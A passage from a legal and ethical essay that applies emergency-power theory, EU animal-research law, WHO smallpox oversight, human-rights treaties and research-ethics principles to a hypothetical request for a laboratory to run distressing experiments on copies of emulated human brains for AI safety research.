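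The Israeli judges agreed with Schmitt that nobody could write precise rules for true emergencies, but they drew the opposite conclusion, that nobody could have permission in advance. Kedmi came closer to Schmitt when he derived a power to act from the state's duty to defend itself, though he still wanted a legal officer to approve each case and the Knesset to take over within a year.

The strongest objection to Schmitt is that he explains who has power but not why anyone should accept what they do with it. A constitution can also divide the decision, so that the official who uses emergency powers is not the one who decides whether an emergency exists. Schmitt's career shows the danger of leaving both powers to one man. He joined the Nazi party in 1933 and a year later published a legal defence of Hitler's killing of rivals.

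Schmitt's theory, applied to the test request, gives the authority to whoever can start the copies and prevent others from interfering. That could be the President or a laboratory that controls the computers, and a copy would have no reason to respect either's decision.

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben turned Schmitt's idea into a warning. In *State of Exception* (2003) he argued that emergency measures, once rare, have become a normal way to govern. In *Homo Sacer* (1995) he illustrated the effect on people with a figure from ancient Roman law whom anyone could kill without committing murder. In his view, the sovereign's basic power is to put people in that position, where law has power over them but does not protect them.

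One chapter of Agamben's *Homo Sacer* is about human experimental subjects. At the Dachau concentration camp, doctors exposed prisoners to the low air pressure of high altitudes, and many died. At Nuremberg, the defence pointed out that American researchers had infected prisoners with malaria. Agamben argues that both groups were available for experiments because they had lost nearly all the rights and expectations we normally attach to a human life, while remaining biologically alive. He does not claim that the two sets of experiments were equally bad. He thinks it is meaningless to speak of voluntary consent in a camp like Dachau, even if the doctors promised a prisoner better conditions.

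A copy fits this description more closely than most of Agamben's own examples, because the laboratory would not have to suspend any law protecting the copy. His remark about consent applies to any copy that expects to be deleted if it refuses.

Critics usually find Agamben's account too sweeping. If camps and democracies both rest on the same power, ethics boards and court cases seem pointless. But the Israeli ruling apparently reduced the use of force, which mattered a great deal to the people it spared. Agamben's account explains well why the copies would be so exposed, but not what an authorizer should do about it.

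### Ackerman and Dyzenhaus

Other theorists think well-designed law can control emergencies. Ackerman (2004), an American constitutional scholar, proposed a scheme for the period after a major terrorist attack. The president could act alone for a week or two, after which the emergency would lapse unless a majority of the legislature renewed it for two months. Each further two-month renewal would need a larger majority, first 60 percent, then 70, then 80, so a small minority could eventually end the emergency. The government would compensate innocent people it had detained.

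The scheme works well for powers that can continue after the reason for them has gone, such as detention without trial. It would do little to protect the copies, because the harm would be over before any vote was required. A copy running a hundred times faster than real time would live through a subjective month in about seven hours, so the laboratory could finish the experiment in the president's first week. Compensation would help the copies only if they were still running. A law for copies would have to require the vote, perhaps with 80 percent in favor, before the first edit.

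A more general objection is that a legislature frightened enough to need these limits may be too frightened to adopt or enforce them. Vermeule (2011) makes a similar objection to Ackerman's ideas about emergency powers in *Self-Defeating Proposals*. Ackerman could reply that a country can adopt the limits while it is calm, which would also be the time to write a law for copies.

David Dyzenhaus, a legal theorist at the University of Toronto, defends a stricter position in *The Constitution of Law* (2006). He argues that a government that acts without law can no longer claim to exercise legal authority, since that authority depends on being able to justify its acts to the people subject to them. Parliament, officials and judges therefore have a duty to find ways of controlling emergency action, such as special tribunals that can see secret evidence. He warns against "black holes", in which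 people have no legal protection, but he worries even more about "grey holes", in which some procedure exists but is too weak to protect anyone and makes the government's actions look lawful.

On Dyzenhaus's view, the test request would require a statute, published criteria, and an independent tribunal with access to the laboratory's data. Somebody would have to speak for the copies, and the tribunal would have to give reasons it could offer to a copy as well as to the public. Of the five theories, this one gives the most weight to the copies' position. The tribunal would probably refuse the request, because it is difficult to imagine what reason it could give to a copy that had said no.

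The weakness of Dyzenhaus's theory is that it depends on judges who are willing to stand up to a government in an emergency. Tbeish lost his case even though it had almost everything Dyzenhaus asks for, including an investigation, a public hearing and judges who read the secret rules. The Court gave little weight to a medical opinion because it came five years after the interrogation, and held against him his refusal to take a lie detector test and his inability to recall details. A copy would find it even harder to prove its case if the laboratory held the only record of what the copy had felt.

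### Gross and open disobedience

Oren Gross, a law professor, doubts that courts or constitutions will keep emergency power within limits. *Chaos and Rules* (Gross 2003) has sections on "increasing dosages" of emergency power and on how people get used to it. Precedents that judges set in a crisis also survive into normal times. He therefore prefers to leave the law as it is and let officials break it if they must. They have to act openly, admit what they have done, and let the public decide afterwards whether to ratify it or punish them. The public might decide through an election, a pardon, a jury's verdict or a law that protects the official from being sued.

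Jung's statement in 2007 resembled the first half of this model, since he announced that he would break the law and explained why. The audiences of *Terror* acted out the second half. The model also keeps the 1999 distinction between power and excuse clearer than later Israeli practice did, because an official who asks for ratification has to admit she had no permission. Israel's security service kept its methods secret, and prosecutors decided the matter without a trial.

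Gross's critics, Dyzenhaus among them, object that officials who expect ratification will not be deterred, and that each ratification will make the next one easier. The public is also not well placed to decide whether to ratify an illegal act, because it usually benefits while someone else suffers, often a member of an unpopular minority.

Under this model, a laboratory director who ran the test without permission would have to publish what she had done, including the records of the 100 copies in distress, and accept prison if the public disapproved. This would be a better safeguard than secret approval because it would discourage anyone who was not very sure of the danger. But, like the necessity defence, it would protect copies only once harming them was a crime.

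### An emergency with no clear start or end

These theorists all had in mind emergencies such as wars, revolts and terrorist attacks, which usually begin with an event everyone can see. AI risk has had no such event so far, and researchers disagree about how large the risk is and when it might become acute. It might also never be clear that the danger had passed, because each new generation of systems could bring it back.

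Schmitt would not be troubled by this, since for him an emergency exists when the sovereign says so. That is a good reason to reject his test here, because a laboratory or a president could declare an emergency whenever they liked. Ackerman's scheme is triggered by an attack, which is missing here, though its requirement of growing majorities to extend emergency powers would be useful against an emergency that never ends. Agamben would regard a permanent AI emergency as confirmation of his theory.

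Under the Israeli statute, the laboratory would have to show that its act was immediately necessary to avert a real danger of severe harm, that there was no alternative, and that the act was reasonable. Immediate necessity is easier to show than it sounds, because the Court requires the act to be urgent, not the danger. The laboratory could argue that safety research takes years and has to begin now. However, the 1999 judgment also required the danger to be certain to materialize, and nobody can say that an AI catastrophe is certain. The laboratory would also have to explain why it had not asked for volunteers among the copies or begun with a single copy.

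Another argument in the 1999 ruling counts against the laboratory. Barak quoted two scholars, Mordechai Kremnitzer and Re'em Segev, who wrote that necessity is for situations nobody could plan for. If a danger is known and may recur, there is time to make rules about it. People have been discussing AI catastrophe for decades, so a government that wanted to allow harm to copies would have had plenty of time to ask its legislature, and this long warning weakens the case for acting outside the law.

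Some AI disasters could still be ordinary emergencies. Suppose an AI system was spreading through hospital networks and switching off equipment, and engineers thought they could find its weak point by making a painful edit to a copy within the hour. That would be close to a ticking bomb case, and an engineer who made the edit might deserve the defence. Unlike an Israeli suspect, though, the copy would not be hiding anything and would have done nothing to cause the danger. The engineer could also ask the copy first, which would take a minute or two. The test request, which the laboratory has had time to plan and write down, does not resemble this case at all.

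### Ratification after the copies are gone

Thomas Jefferson thought that he had gone beyond the Constitution when he bought Louisiana from France in 1803, and he wanted Congress to ratify the purchase. He compared himself to a guardian who spends a child's money on neighbouring land and explains himself when the child grows up: "I pretend to no right to bind you: you may disavow me". Ratification is worth something in this comparison because the person whose money was spent eventually decides whether that was acceptable, and the guardian risks being told no.

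If the laboratory erases its copies at the end of the month, nobody can give that answer. Voters could still forgive the director, and a court could acquit her, but they would be forgiving her for what she did to somebody else. Even if the person who was scanned survived the scan, they could not speak for the copies, because they would not remember the month. A new copy made from the original scan would not remember it either, but it could read the records and say what it thought somebody with its values would have accepted.

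The laboratory could instead pause each copy at the end and keep it, with its memory of the month intact, until a court or commission was ready to hear it. The 100 would have to be able to speak freely, so nobody could edit them between the experiment and the hearing or make their survival depend on what they said. An edit during the month might have changed their judgment, so the commission would also need to hear from unedited copies. The 100 might disagree about whether the experiment had been worth it, and if some said it had not, the director would have to be ready to go to prison under Gross's model.

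## International bodies: the European great-ape clause and rights no emergency suspends

A government that approved the test request would be judging an emergency in its own country, and its laboratories might profit from its decision. Other governments could act as a check. The European Union (EU), for example, has a procedure for deciding whether a member state may experiment on chimpanzees and other great apes in an emergency. The World Health Organization (WHO) has overseen research on live smallpox virus for more than 25 years. Human rights law is stricter than either and forbids experiments on people without their consent, even in an emergency.

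### The great-ape clause

The European Union's animal research law, *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), does not cover emulations, but it bans experiments on great apes. Its preamble gives the reason that they are the closest species to human beings, with "the most advanced social and behavioural skills". A faithful copy of a human would have more of those skills than any ape. The ban changed little for scientists. *EU Proposal Would Spare Great Apes From Medical Research* (Bai, 2008) reported that nobody had tested on great apes in the EU for six years and that four countries, including Britain, already had their own bans.

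Article 55, in the directive's *Final Provisions*, allows an exception, which works as follows.

1. A member state must have justifiable grounds for believing that action is essential because of an unexpected outbreak of a life-threatening or debilitating condition in humans. It may also act to preserve the apes' own species.
2. It must show that no other species and no alternative method would serve. The research has to aim at preventing, diagnosing or treating human disease, at developing or testing products for that purpose, or at preserving the species, so basic research does not qualify.
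3. The state may then adopt a provisional measure allowing the experiments.
4. It must immediately inform the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the other member states, with its reasons and evidence.
5. Within 30 days the Commission must put the matter before a committee of officials from the member states. It then either authorizes the measure for a fixed period or requires the state to revoke it.

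The committee votes by qualified majority, normally 55 percent of the states representing 65 percent of the EU's population. If the committee did not support the Commission, the directive originally gave national ministers up to three more months to take up the matter. A 2011 reform of EU procedure replaced that stage with an appeal committee. Article 55 does not require the state to wait for any of these steps before the experiments begin.

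The directive has a similar exception for extreme suffering. It bans any procedure likely to cause lasting severe pain, suffering or distress that cannot be relieved. A state may provisionally lift this ban "for exceptional and scientifically justifiable reasons", and the same committee reviews the measure. According to a European Parliament summary, legislators added this clause for possible future situations and wanted any permission to be temporary and under EU control.

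This route covers every animal in the directive and requires no outbreak or threat to human life. A state would therefore need a more specific reason to give a chimpanzee a mild injection than to cause a dog severe, lasting pain. *The Upper Limits of Pain and Suffering in Animal Research* (2015) supports a fixed limit, which few animal research laws have, but argues that the directive needs revision. Without better standards for exceptions, it warns, reviewers may keep using loose assessments of risk and benefit to justify morally questionable research.

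### Whether any state has used it

As far as is known, no member state has invoked either route, though the evidence is better for apes. The European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026) lists the 4,392 primates that laboratories in the EU and Norway used for the first time in 2023. Most were cynomolgus monkeys. None were great apes, and there were none in 2018 or 2022 either.

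The COVID-19 pandemic came close to the emergency the clause describes, but no state is known to have asked to use apes. Researchers tested vaccines on macaques, so a government could hardly have claimed that no other species would do. The clause has therefore never been tested by a case where only an ape would do.

The statistics are less informative about suffering. Severe procedures made up just under 9 percent of some 8 million uses of animals in 2023, or roughly 700,000. They need the exception only if the suffering is both long-lasting and impossible to relieve. States may have avoided the exception out of restraint, or because national regulators seldom decide that a procedure would cause such suffering.

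### Copies under the two exceptions

If copies had the same protection as apes, the laboratory would probably lose, because an AI catastrophe is not in itself a clinical condition. Even if the laboratory feared that someone would use AI to design a new disease, a state might have to wait until people fell ill, because the clause refers to an outbreak.

The laboratory could also invoke the clause on preserving a species. In 2014 Kelly Warfield and colleagues reported testing an Ebola vaccine on captive chimpanzees in the United States, in the hope of protecting wild ones. The laboratory could say that its experiment would likewise protect all future emulations from a catastrophe. But the researchers hoped the vaccine would be safe for the chimpanzees, whereas the laboratory expects to cause severe distress.

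The route for extreme suffering suits the laboratory better, since it is open to basic research and requires only exceptional scientific reasons. The laboratory might even argue that it needs no exception, because its staff can relieve the distress at any moment by pausing the copy, or because a month does not count as long-lasting. A fast copy could live through that month in hours, so a regulator would have to count time as the copy experiences it. The regulator would also have to ask whether the staff would actually pause the copy, not just whether they could.

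The review would also come too late, as it would under Ackerman's scheme, because the laboratory could finish while the Commission still had 29 days to call the committee. Requiring the committee to vote first would delay the work by weeks or months, but a laboratory doing long-term safety research could wait that long.

### The smallpox deadlines

Unlike the EU committee, the World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states vote, has a record of how it responds when the same states ask again for more time. In 1980 it declared that smallpox was gone from nature. Laboratories gave up or destroyed their samples until only two known stocks of the live virus remained, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow that Russia later moved to Siberia. WHO experts recommended destroying both.

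| Date for destruction | What happened |
|---|---|
| End of 1993 | Scientists wanted more time to study the virus's genes |
| June 1995 | The WHO's executive board put off a decision |
| June 1999 | The Assembly chose this date in 1996 and dropped it a month before it fell due |
| End of 2002 | The Assembly allowed research to continue with no new date |

In its 2002 resolution, the Assembly still called the extension temporary and said all approved research should be "time-limited". In 2011 the United States and Russia sought to wait five more years before the next discussion. Iran and others resisted, and the Assembly agreed to return to the question in three years. It debated the question again in 2014 and 2019 but set no date.

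There were serious reasons for the delays. In the 1990s a defector described a Soviet programme to turn smallpox into a weapon, and governments feared that some country had kept secret stocks. The research also helped produce tecovirimat, which the FDA approved in 2018 as the first drug for smallpox. But each success gave scientists more to study. A body that approved the test request for a year to reduce the risk from AI could expect a similar request the next year.

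The WHO's system for reviewing individual projects is more impressive than its deadlines. Since 1999 the programme has had an Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (variola causes smallpox), with members from all the WHO's regions. A smaller scientific group reviews each proposal, asking whether the work is essential for public health and whether it could use a related virus or a fragment of DNA instead of live virus. Only the two official laboratories may do the work, and WHO teams regularly inspect them.

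A committee like the one for smallpox research could ask whether a laboratory needed to run conscious emulations or could learn the same thing from a model of one brain circuit. It would also stop a laboratory from moving to the country with the weakest oversight. But the smallpox committee exists to protect people from the virus. When American researchers infected macaques with smallpox to develop an animal model of the disease, many of the monkeys died, and whether that was acceptable was mainly a matter for the boards that review animal research. A committee for emulations would therefore need members whose job was to represent the emulations' interests.

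The system also depends on the two countries it supervises. The Assembly's resolutions are recommendations, so it could not have forced either country to destroy its stock. In January 2025 the United States gave a year's notice that it was leaving the WHO, and when that year ended, one of the stocks was in a country outside the organization that oversees it. Inspectors also cannot check stocks that nobody has declared. In 2014 workers clearing a storeroom near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, some of which still held live virus.

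A brain scan would be much easier to hide than a vial of smallpox, and somebody could copy it to another country in hours. Destroying every known stock of smallpox does not make the virus impossible to recover, because its genetic sequence is public. In 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail. An international body that ordered a laboratory to delete its scans would have similar trouble confirming that nobody could run the emulations again.

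### A right that no emergency suspends

The United Nations adopted the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1966, and it now binds more than 170 states. Article 7 forbids torture and cruel treatment. With the Nazi doctors in mind, the drafters added that "no one shall be subjected without his free consent to medical or scientific experimentation."

Article 4 lets governments suspend some of the Covenant's rights during an officially proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". It also lists rights they may never suspend, which lawyers call non-derogable. The list includes Article 7, so a government may restrict travel to fight an epidemic but may not experiment on people who refuse. Article 16, which gives everyone the right to recognition as a person before the law, is also on the list.

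The ban applies however large the benefit. If the Covenant protects the copies, neither a national security finding like the American President's nor a majority in parliament would exempt the laboratory, which would need each copy's free consent. The Human Rights Committee, the 18 experts who monitor the Covenant, has said that people in detention need special protection because their consent may not be free. Copies that can leave only if the laboratory lets them are in much the same position.

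The Declaration of Helsinki applies a similar principle to medical research. The World Medical Association adopted it in 1964 and revised it in October 2024, after the COVID-19 pandemic. The new version accepts that doctors may urgently need new knowledge in a public health emergency, but still requires them to follow the declaration's ethical principles. It also states that the search for knowledge can never take precedence over participants' rights and interests.

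The declaration does allow research on patients who cannot consent, including emergency research similar to the PolyHeme trial, if the condition that prevents consent is a necessary feature of the group being studied. If a study offers such patients no benefit, it may involve only minimal risk and burden. The declaration covers medical research on identifiable human data, which could include work on a scan, and it expects everyone involved, not only doctors, to uphold its principles. But it is not a treaty, and engineers running the experiment might not think of their work as medical research.

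Enforcement of the Covenant is weak too. In 2006 the Human Rights Committee told the United States that its rules allowed waivers of consent in individual and national emergencies, and reminded it that no emergency can suspend Article 7. The United States could reply that those waivers mostly concern treatment that may help the patient. The emergency rule behind the PolyHeme trial and the President's power to waive soldiers' consent remain in force. When the United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, it declared that people could not rely directly on the Covenant's main articles in American courts. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it.

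### Could "no one" include a copy?

Article 7 plainly protects a living source person, so scanning them without consent would breach it. Whether it also protects the copies depends on whom the words "no one" cover.

The case for including emulations starts with the article's purpose, which the Human Rights Committee describes as protecting the dignity and the physical and mental integrity of the individual. The Committee also says that the article covers acts causing mental suffering. If a copy is conscious, deliberately distressing it for a month would cause that kind of suffering. The copy would also remember being a person the Covenant protected the day before. It would have the same values, memories and fear of pain, so it would be strange if it had lost that protection while it was asleep.

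Another reason not to let governments choose whom the words cover is that a state could then escape a right that no emergency can suspend by declaring that its victims are not people. Article 16 exists partly to prevent this, and the American laws denying personhood to software would conflict with it if it covered copies.

Opponents can answer that the Covenant protects only humans. Its preamble refers to "all members of the human family", and Article 6 gives the right to life to "every human being". The ordinary rules of treaty interpretation require reading the text as a whole, so "no one" appears to mean no human being. The states that joined agreed to limit their powers over humans. A broader meaning would impose duties that they never accepted and could not suspend even in an emergency.

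Admitting a copy under Article 7 need not give it every other right in the treaty. Article 25 reserves voting for citizens, so a state could recognize a copy's right not to suffer in an experiment without giving it a vote. This should ease any worry about the flooded elections described in an earlier section.

Courts have reached mixed results in cases about the legal status of chimpanzees. In 2008 Austria's Supreme Court refused to appoint a guardian for Matthew Hiasl Pan, a chimpanzee whose supporters wanted the courts to treat him as a person. In 2016 an Argentine judge ruled that Cecilia, a chimpanzee living alone in a zoo, had rights, and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil. Neither court was interpreting Article 7, and the chimpanzees, unlike emulations of human brains, had no human memories.

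A closer guide may be *Vo v. France*, a 2004 case about a woman who lost her pregnancy through a doctor's mistake. The European Court of Human Rights declined to decide whether "everyone" in the European Convention's right to life included a fetus, and left the question largely to each state. An international court might well do the same with copies, since governments disagree and the science of consciousness is unsettled. The copies' protection would then depend on the country where the laboratory ran them, which is the problem an international rule should solve.

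A faithful copy of a human seems to fall within the article's purpose, though its drafters probably did not intend to cover one. Governments could avoid the argument by adopting a new agreement that names emulations. It would bind only the countries that joined, but it could be much clearer than a court's reading of a text from 1966.

### What other governments can check

The EU procedure shows that an international body can add outside scrutiny and enforcement. A state that wants to experiment must explain its reasons to the 26 other members, most of which have no stake in its laboratories' success. They can ask why their own scientists manage without the experiment. Unlike the WHO, the Commission can also enforce its decision by taking a state that ignores it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines.

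But the other states have a stake in the decision, which a judge should not have. All of them would benefit if an experiment on a chimpanzee stopped a pandemic, or if the test request lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe. An international committee can therefore stop one country from exaggerating the danger for its own advantage, yet still agree too readily to let the copies be harmed. The Covenant avoids this problem by giving governments no vote, but only for those it protects.

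If an experiment needs a committee's approval and the committee cannot agree, the copies stay safe. Smallpox research, by contrast, continued while governments argued about when to end it. An agreement on copies should therefore make permission lapse unless members renew it, so that disagreement ends the experiment.

### AI bodies and the US-China dialogue

No international body has the power to approve or refuse an AI experiment of this kind. The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's reports are meant to inform governments without telling them what to do, and the dialogue is a forum for discussion. Several governments also have AI safety institutes that work together through an international network. They test systems and compare methods but do not license research.

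The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries, opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. Parties must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities, or companies acting for them, use AI. The treaty generally exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. The request to run tests on brain emulations would probably fall within that exemption unless a court decided that the emulations had such rights.

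The United States and China agreed on talks in September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Axios reported that the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September. The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) gives the Chinese name, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November. Because the leading AI companies are in these two countries, the talks could eventually weaken a laboratory's claim that it must harm copies before a rival does. So far the dialogue has no published rules for experiments, and neither government has shown that it wants rules for emulations.

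The UN Security Council has stronger powers. Its decisions can bind every member state, and in 2004 it ordered all of them to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed it on the dangers of AI, according to the Associated Press' *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). The Council could order states to stop dangerous work, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a decision. It might not be able to approve the test request, because many international lawyers hold that even the Council may not authorize torture. But that limit would help the copies only if they counted as people under the ban on torture.

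None of these bodies is known to have addressed emulations or the welfare of digital minds. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, came closest in its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which says that AI systems should not receive legal personality. Like the American state laws, the recommendation aims to keep humans responsible for what their machines do. UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology, adopted in November 2025, covers the privacy of data from people's brains. It could help a source person object to misuse of a scan, but it sets out no procedure for deciding what a laboratory may do to a copy.

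## When those who decide gain and the emulations pay

Every authorizer considered so far is a human or a group of humans, who would gain if the requested tests helped avert a catastrophe. A source person who survived the scan would be safer, and one who died in it might have surviving children who would be safer. Members of ethics boards, voters, presidents and officials in other countries all live in the world the laboratory says it wants to protect. The laboratory also has money at stake. Bradley and Saad point out that emulations would cost far more to develop than to run, so a company that had made one could profit by selling the work of many copies. The copies used in the tests would bear the harm, and if the laboratory erased them after a month, they would not benefit from a safer world.

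### Judging one's own cause

Under an old legal rule, nobody may judge their own case. In 1852 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set aside a decision that Lord Cottenham had made as Lord Chancellor in favour of a canal company, because he owned shares in it. One of the judges said nobody could suppose that the shares had influenced him. But the losing side had no way to check, and a biased judge may not notice his own bias.

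An honest authorizer of the test request is in Cottenham's position. She may sincerely try to weigh the copies' distress against the danger to everyone else, and she may get the answer right. But she would be comparing a danger to her own family with the suffering of strangers, who would have no reason to trust the result.

Judges who pay taxes hear tax cases all the time, but their interest doesn't set them apart from either side, because the person suing the tax office is a taxpayer too. In the test request, everyone who shares the authorizer's interest is on one side and the copies are on the other, so the tax cases don't show that a widely shared interest can never be a reason to exclude someone.

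A harder objection is that somebody still has to decide, even if the rule excludes every human. American courts handle this problem with the rule of necessity, which lets judges hear a case when no judge without a stake is available. In 1980 the Supreme Court used it to rule on a dispute over federal judges' pay, including that of its own members. A laboratory could argue that an AI catastrophe calls for the same exception. But the rule of necessity exists so that people with a legal claim aren't left without a court, and the laboratory has no prior claim on the copies. It also applies only when nobody else can decide, and an unedited copy could decide for itself, knowing that the harm might fall on it.

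### What a small bias does

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the authorizer's interest could matter. The total harm to the copies is *H* = 100, and the benefit of averting the catastrophe is *B* = 1,000,000 in the same units. The experiment has a probability *p* of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. An impartial authorizer who adds up harms and benefits approves when *p* × *B* is greater than *H*, which means when *p* is greater than *H*/*B*, or 1 in 10,000.

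Suppose the authorizer feels only 1 percent of the copies' harm. To her it counts as 1 unit, so she approves when the chance of success is better than 1 in 1,000,000. If she also trusts a laboratory that has overestimated that chance tenfold, she will approve when the real chance is only 1 in 10,000,000.

| Authorizer | Harm as she feels it | Approves if the real chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|
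| Impartial | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Feels 10 percent of the harm | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Feels 1 percent of the harm | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Feels 1 percent, and overestimates the chance tenfold | 1 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected benefit is 10 units and the harm is 100. The impartial authorizer refuses, but the one who feels 1 percent of the harm approves. If a hundred laboratories brought her similar requests, each would seem worthwhile to her and she would approve them all. The emulations would then suffer 10,000 units of harm for an expected benefit of 1,000 units to the living.

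When an experiment has a high enough chance of preventing a catastrophe, the bias does not change the decision. At 1 in 100, both authorizers approve, as would most people who think harms and benefits can be added up. So the conflict of interest does not prove that a particular approval was wrong. It matters most for experiments with a small chance of preventing an enormous harm, and much research on catastrophic risk may be of this kind.

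The same discount can also come from honest doubt. An impartial authorizer who thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that copies can feel anything would expect 1 unit of harm, and her threshold would also be 1 in 1,000,000. Nobody could tell from her decision whether she doubted that the copies were conscious or just didn't care much about them. She might not know herself, since doubting that someone can suffer is convenient for anyone who benefits from the suffering. This is a good reason to adopt Sandberg's assumption that an emulation may have the same mental properties as the original, which would stop authorizers from choosing their own discount.

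Some philosophers would reject both thresholds. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that adding up gains and losses across a population treats separate people as if they were one. T. M. Scanlon proposed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) comparing the objections that individuals could raise instead. At the impartial threshold, each living person gains at most a 1 in 10,000 reduction in their chance of dying, which is slightly less than an American's yearly risk of dying on the roads. Each copy takes on a 1 in 10 chance of a month of severe distress. On Scanlon's view, a living person would have only a weak objection to forgoing that reduction if getting it meant imposing that risk on each copy, and the objection would be no stronger because billions of others shared it.

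Such a view might still allow the experiment if the chance of success were very high, since someone who will probably die without it has a serious complaint too. Other critics of adding up would refuse even then, because the laboratory would be using the copies as a means. A more accurate estimate of *H*/*B* would not help either group decide.

### Choosing not to know

An authorizer can also keep believing the harm is small by not finding out about it. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people do this when money is at stake. Players chose between option A, which paid them $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which paid each person $5. When players could see both amounts, 74 percent chose B.

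In another version, players saw only their own payments. There was an even chance that the stranger's payments were swapped, which made A better for both people. Players could find out for free by clicking a button, but about half did not. Among players whose interests conflicted with the stranger's, only 37 percent chose the fair option, and everyone who had not clicked took the $6. The experimenters concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

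Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, wondered whether there was a more ordinary explanation, such as players not bothering to click, wanting their money sooner, or feeling that doing nothing was less bad than doing harm. They replaced the button with two paper folders, only one of which revealed the stranger's payments, so that both choices took the same effort. They also paid players in a way that hid who had chosen what, even from the experimenters. The share choosing the fair option fell from 78 percent to 22 percent, but only 27 students made decisions, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

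Experiments of this type show the same effect overall, but it is smaller than in the original experiment. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 treatment effects from 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. Forty percent of participants avoided information that was easy to get, and altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower than when participants received the information, compared with a drop of 37 points in the original experiment.

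The effect also depends on the setting. *Strategic Ignorance with Third-Party Information Provision* (2023), a research plan registered before the main data were collected, reports that a first attempt to reproduce the result with 116 pairs of players did not find a statistically significant drop in generosity. Pilot studies suggested that small changes to the wording or the screen could move the share of people who avoided the information from almost none to a majority. The plan also describes a 2019 experiment by Lind and colleagues, in which 78 percent of players chose to see the information when no third party was involved, and 94 percent did when they knew a third party might tell them anyway.

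Officials deciding about a catastrophe are in a different position from students deciding about a few dollars. An official has to defend her decision in public, which might make her examine the facts more carefully. But she can also approve the test request after reading only a summary, and each member of a committee can assume that someone else has read the data. American atomic officials had a stronger incentive than the students to avoid the facts about the plutonium patients, and they kept those facts from others as well.

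These findings suggest some easy improvements. Rules could require the laboratory to put the copies' records in front of the authorizer, so that she would have to make an effort to avoid them. They could also give someone outside the laboratory the right to tell her what she had missed. Vu, the first author of the 2023 review, suggests that strong moral language threatens people's self-image and so encourages them to look away, though she says this needs more testing. If she is right, the records should describe what happened to the copies without accusing the authorizer. But some information would not exist until the laboratory had hurt somebody, and a well-informed authorizer would still gain from authorizing the harm.

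### Asking the deciders to go first

In his 1969 essay "Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects", the philosopher Hans Jonas proposed an order for recruiting research subjects. Researchers should start with themselves and then turn to the people who best understand the project and share its aims. People who are poor, badly informed or unable to refuse freely should come last. Jonas knew that this reversed the convenient order, because the people at the top of his list are the hardest to recruit. The President's Council on Bioethics discussed the essay at its *Sixth Meeting* (2002).

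Under Jonas's rule, the laboratory would first scan its own director and safety researchers. Their copies would understand the experiment and care about its purpose, while a paid volunteer's copies might not. But Jonas also cared about freedom, and even the director's copy would be less free than almost any human subject, because the laboratory controls the computer it runs on.

In *Beyond voluntary consent*, Fethe (1993) argues that giving priority to committed people adds little to the ordinary requirement of free and informed consent and may weaken it. This might happen in an AI laboratory. A researcher who has spent ten years warning about catastrophe may feel that she cannot decently refuse, and her copies would wake with the same feeling. Her colleagues would also know if she refused. The people who most fear a catastrophe may also be the worst judges of whether a particular experiment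 will prevent it.

Jonas allowed for emergencies. He distinguished averting a disaster from promoting a good, and thought that most medical progress was of the second kind, which society could pursue more slowly if necessary. An AI catastrophe would be a disaster, so a laboratory could claim that his stricter standards do not apply to its experiments. It would then have to show that the particular experiment would avert the disaster, rather than add to a general understanding of AI.

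Point 5 of *The Nuremberg Code* forbids experiments that researchers have reason to believe will cause death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps, in those experiments where the experimental physicians also serve as subjects." The ban seems to cover the test request if the laboratory plans to erase its copies or if a month of severe distress would disable them. The engineers could not use the exception, because nobody can edit a living engineer's brain in this way. An engineer could only send a copy, which would be a different person by the time it suffered.

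The exception is also weaker than it sounds. In 1900 the members of a US Army commission on yellow fever in Cuba agreed to experiment on themselves. James Carroll let an infected mosquito bite him and nearly died, and Jesse Lazear caught the disease and died. Walter Reed, their leader, was in Washington at the time and never infected himself. He later recruited soldiers and Spanish immigrants, and offered the immigrants gold. Researchers who share a risk may be more careful with it, but sharing it does not give them a right to expose other people, and the Code's first point still requires every subject's consent. That point also makes everyone who starts, directs or takes part in the experiment personally responsible for checking the consent, so the laboratory's staff could not simply rely on an authorizer's signature.

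The obvious adaptation is to make the authorizers supply the copies. A minister who had to send 1,000 copies of herself would probably review the application more carefully. If this raised the share of the harm she felt from 1 percent to 10 percent, her threshold would rise to 1 in 100,000, which is still ten times too low. The rule would also tend to select ministers who believed strongly in the experiment, because the others would decline. If those believers overestimated the chance of success tenfold, the real threshold would fall back to 1 in 1,000,000, the same as without the rule.

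Letting each of the minister's copies refuse any edit before it is made would protect them better, but that safeguard would work equally well for copies of somebody else.

### An advocate with a veto

Another remedy is to appoint an advocate whose only job is to speak for the copies. She could read all the laboratory's records, talk to the copies in private, and stop the experiment at any time. Unlike a guardian on an ethics board, she would not need to persuade anyone else to stop it. Her silence would count as refusal, just as emergency powers lapse unless a legislature renews them.

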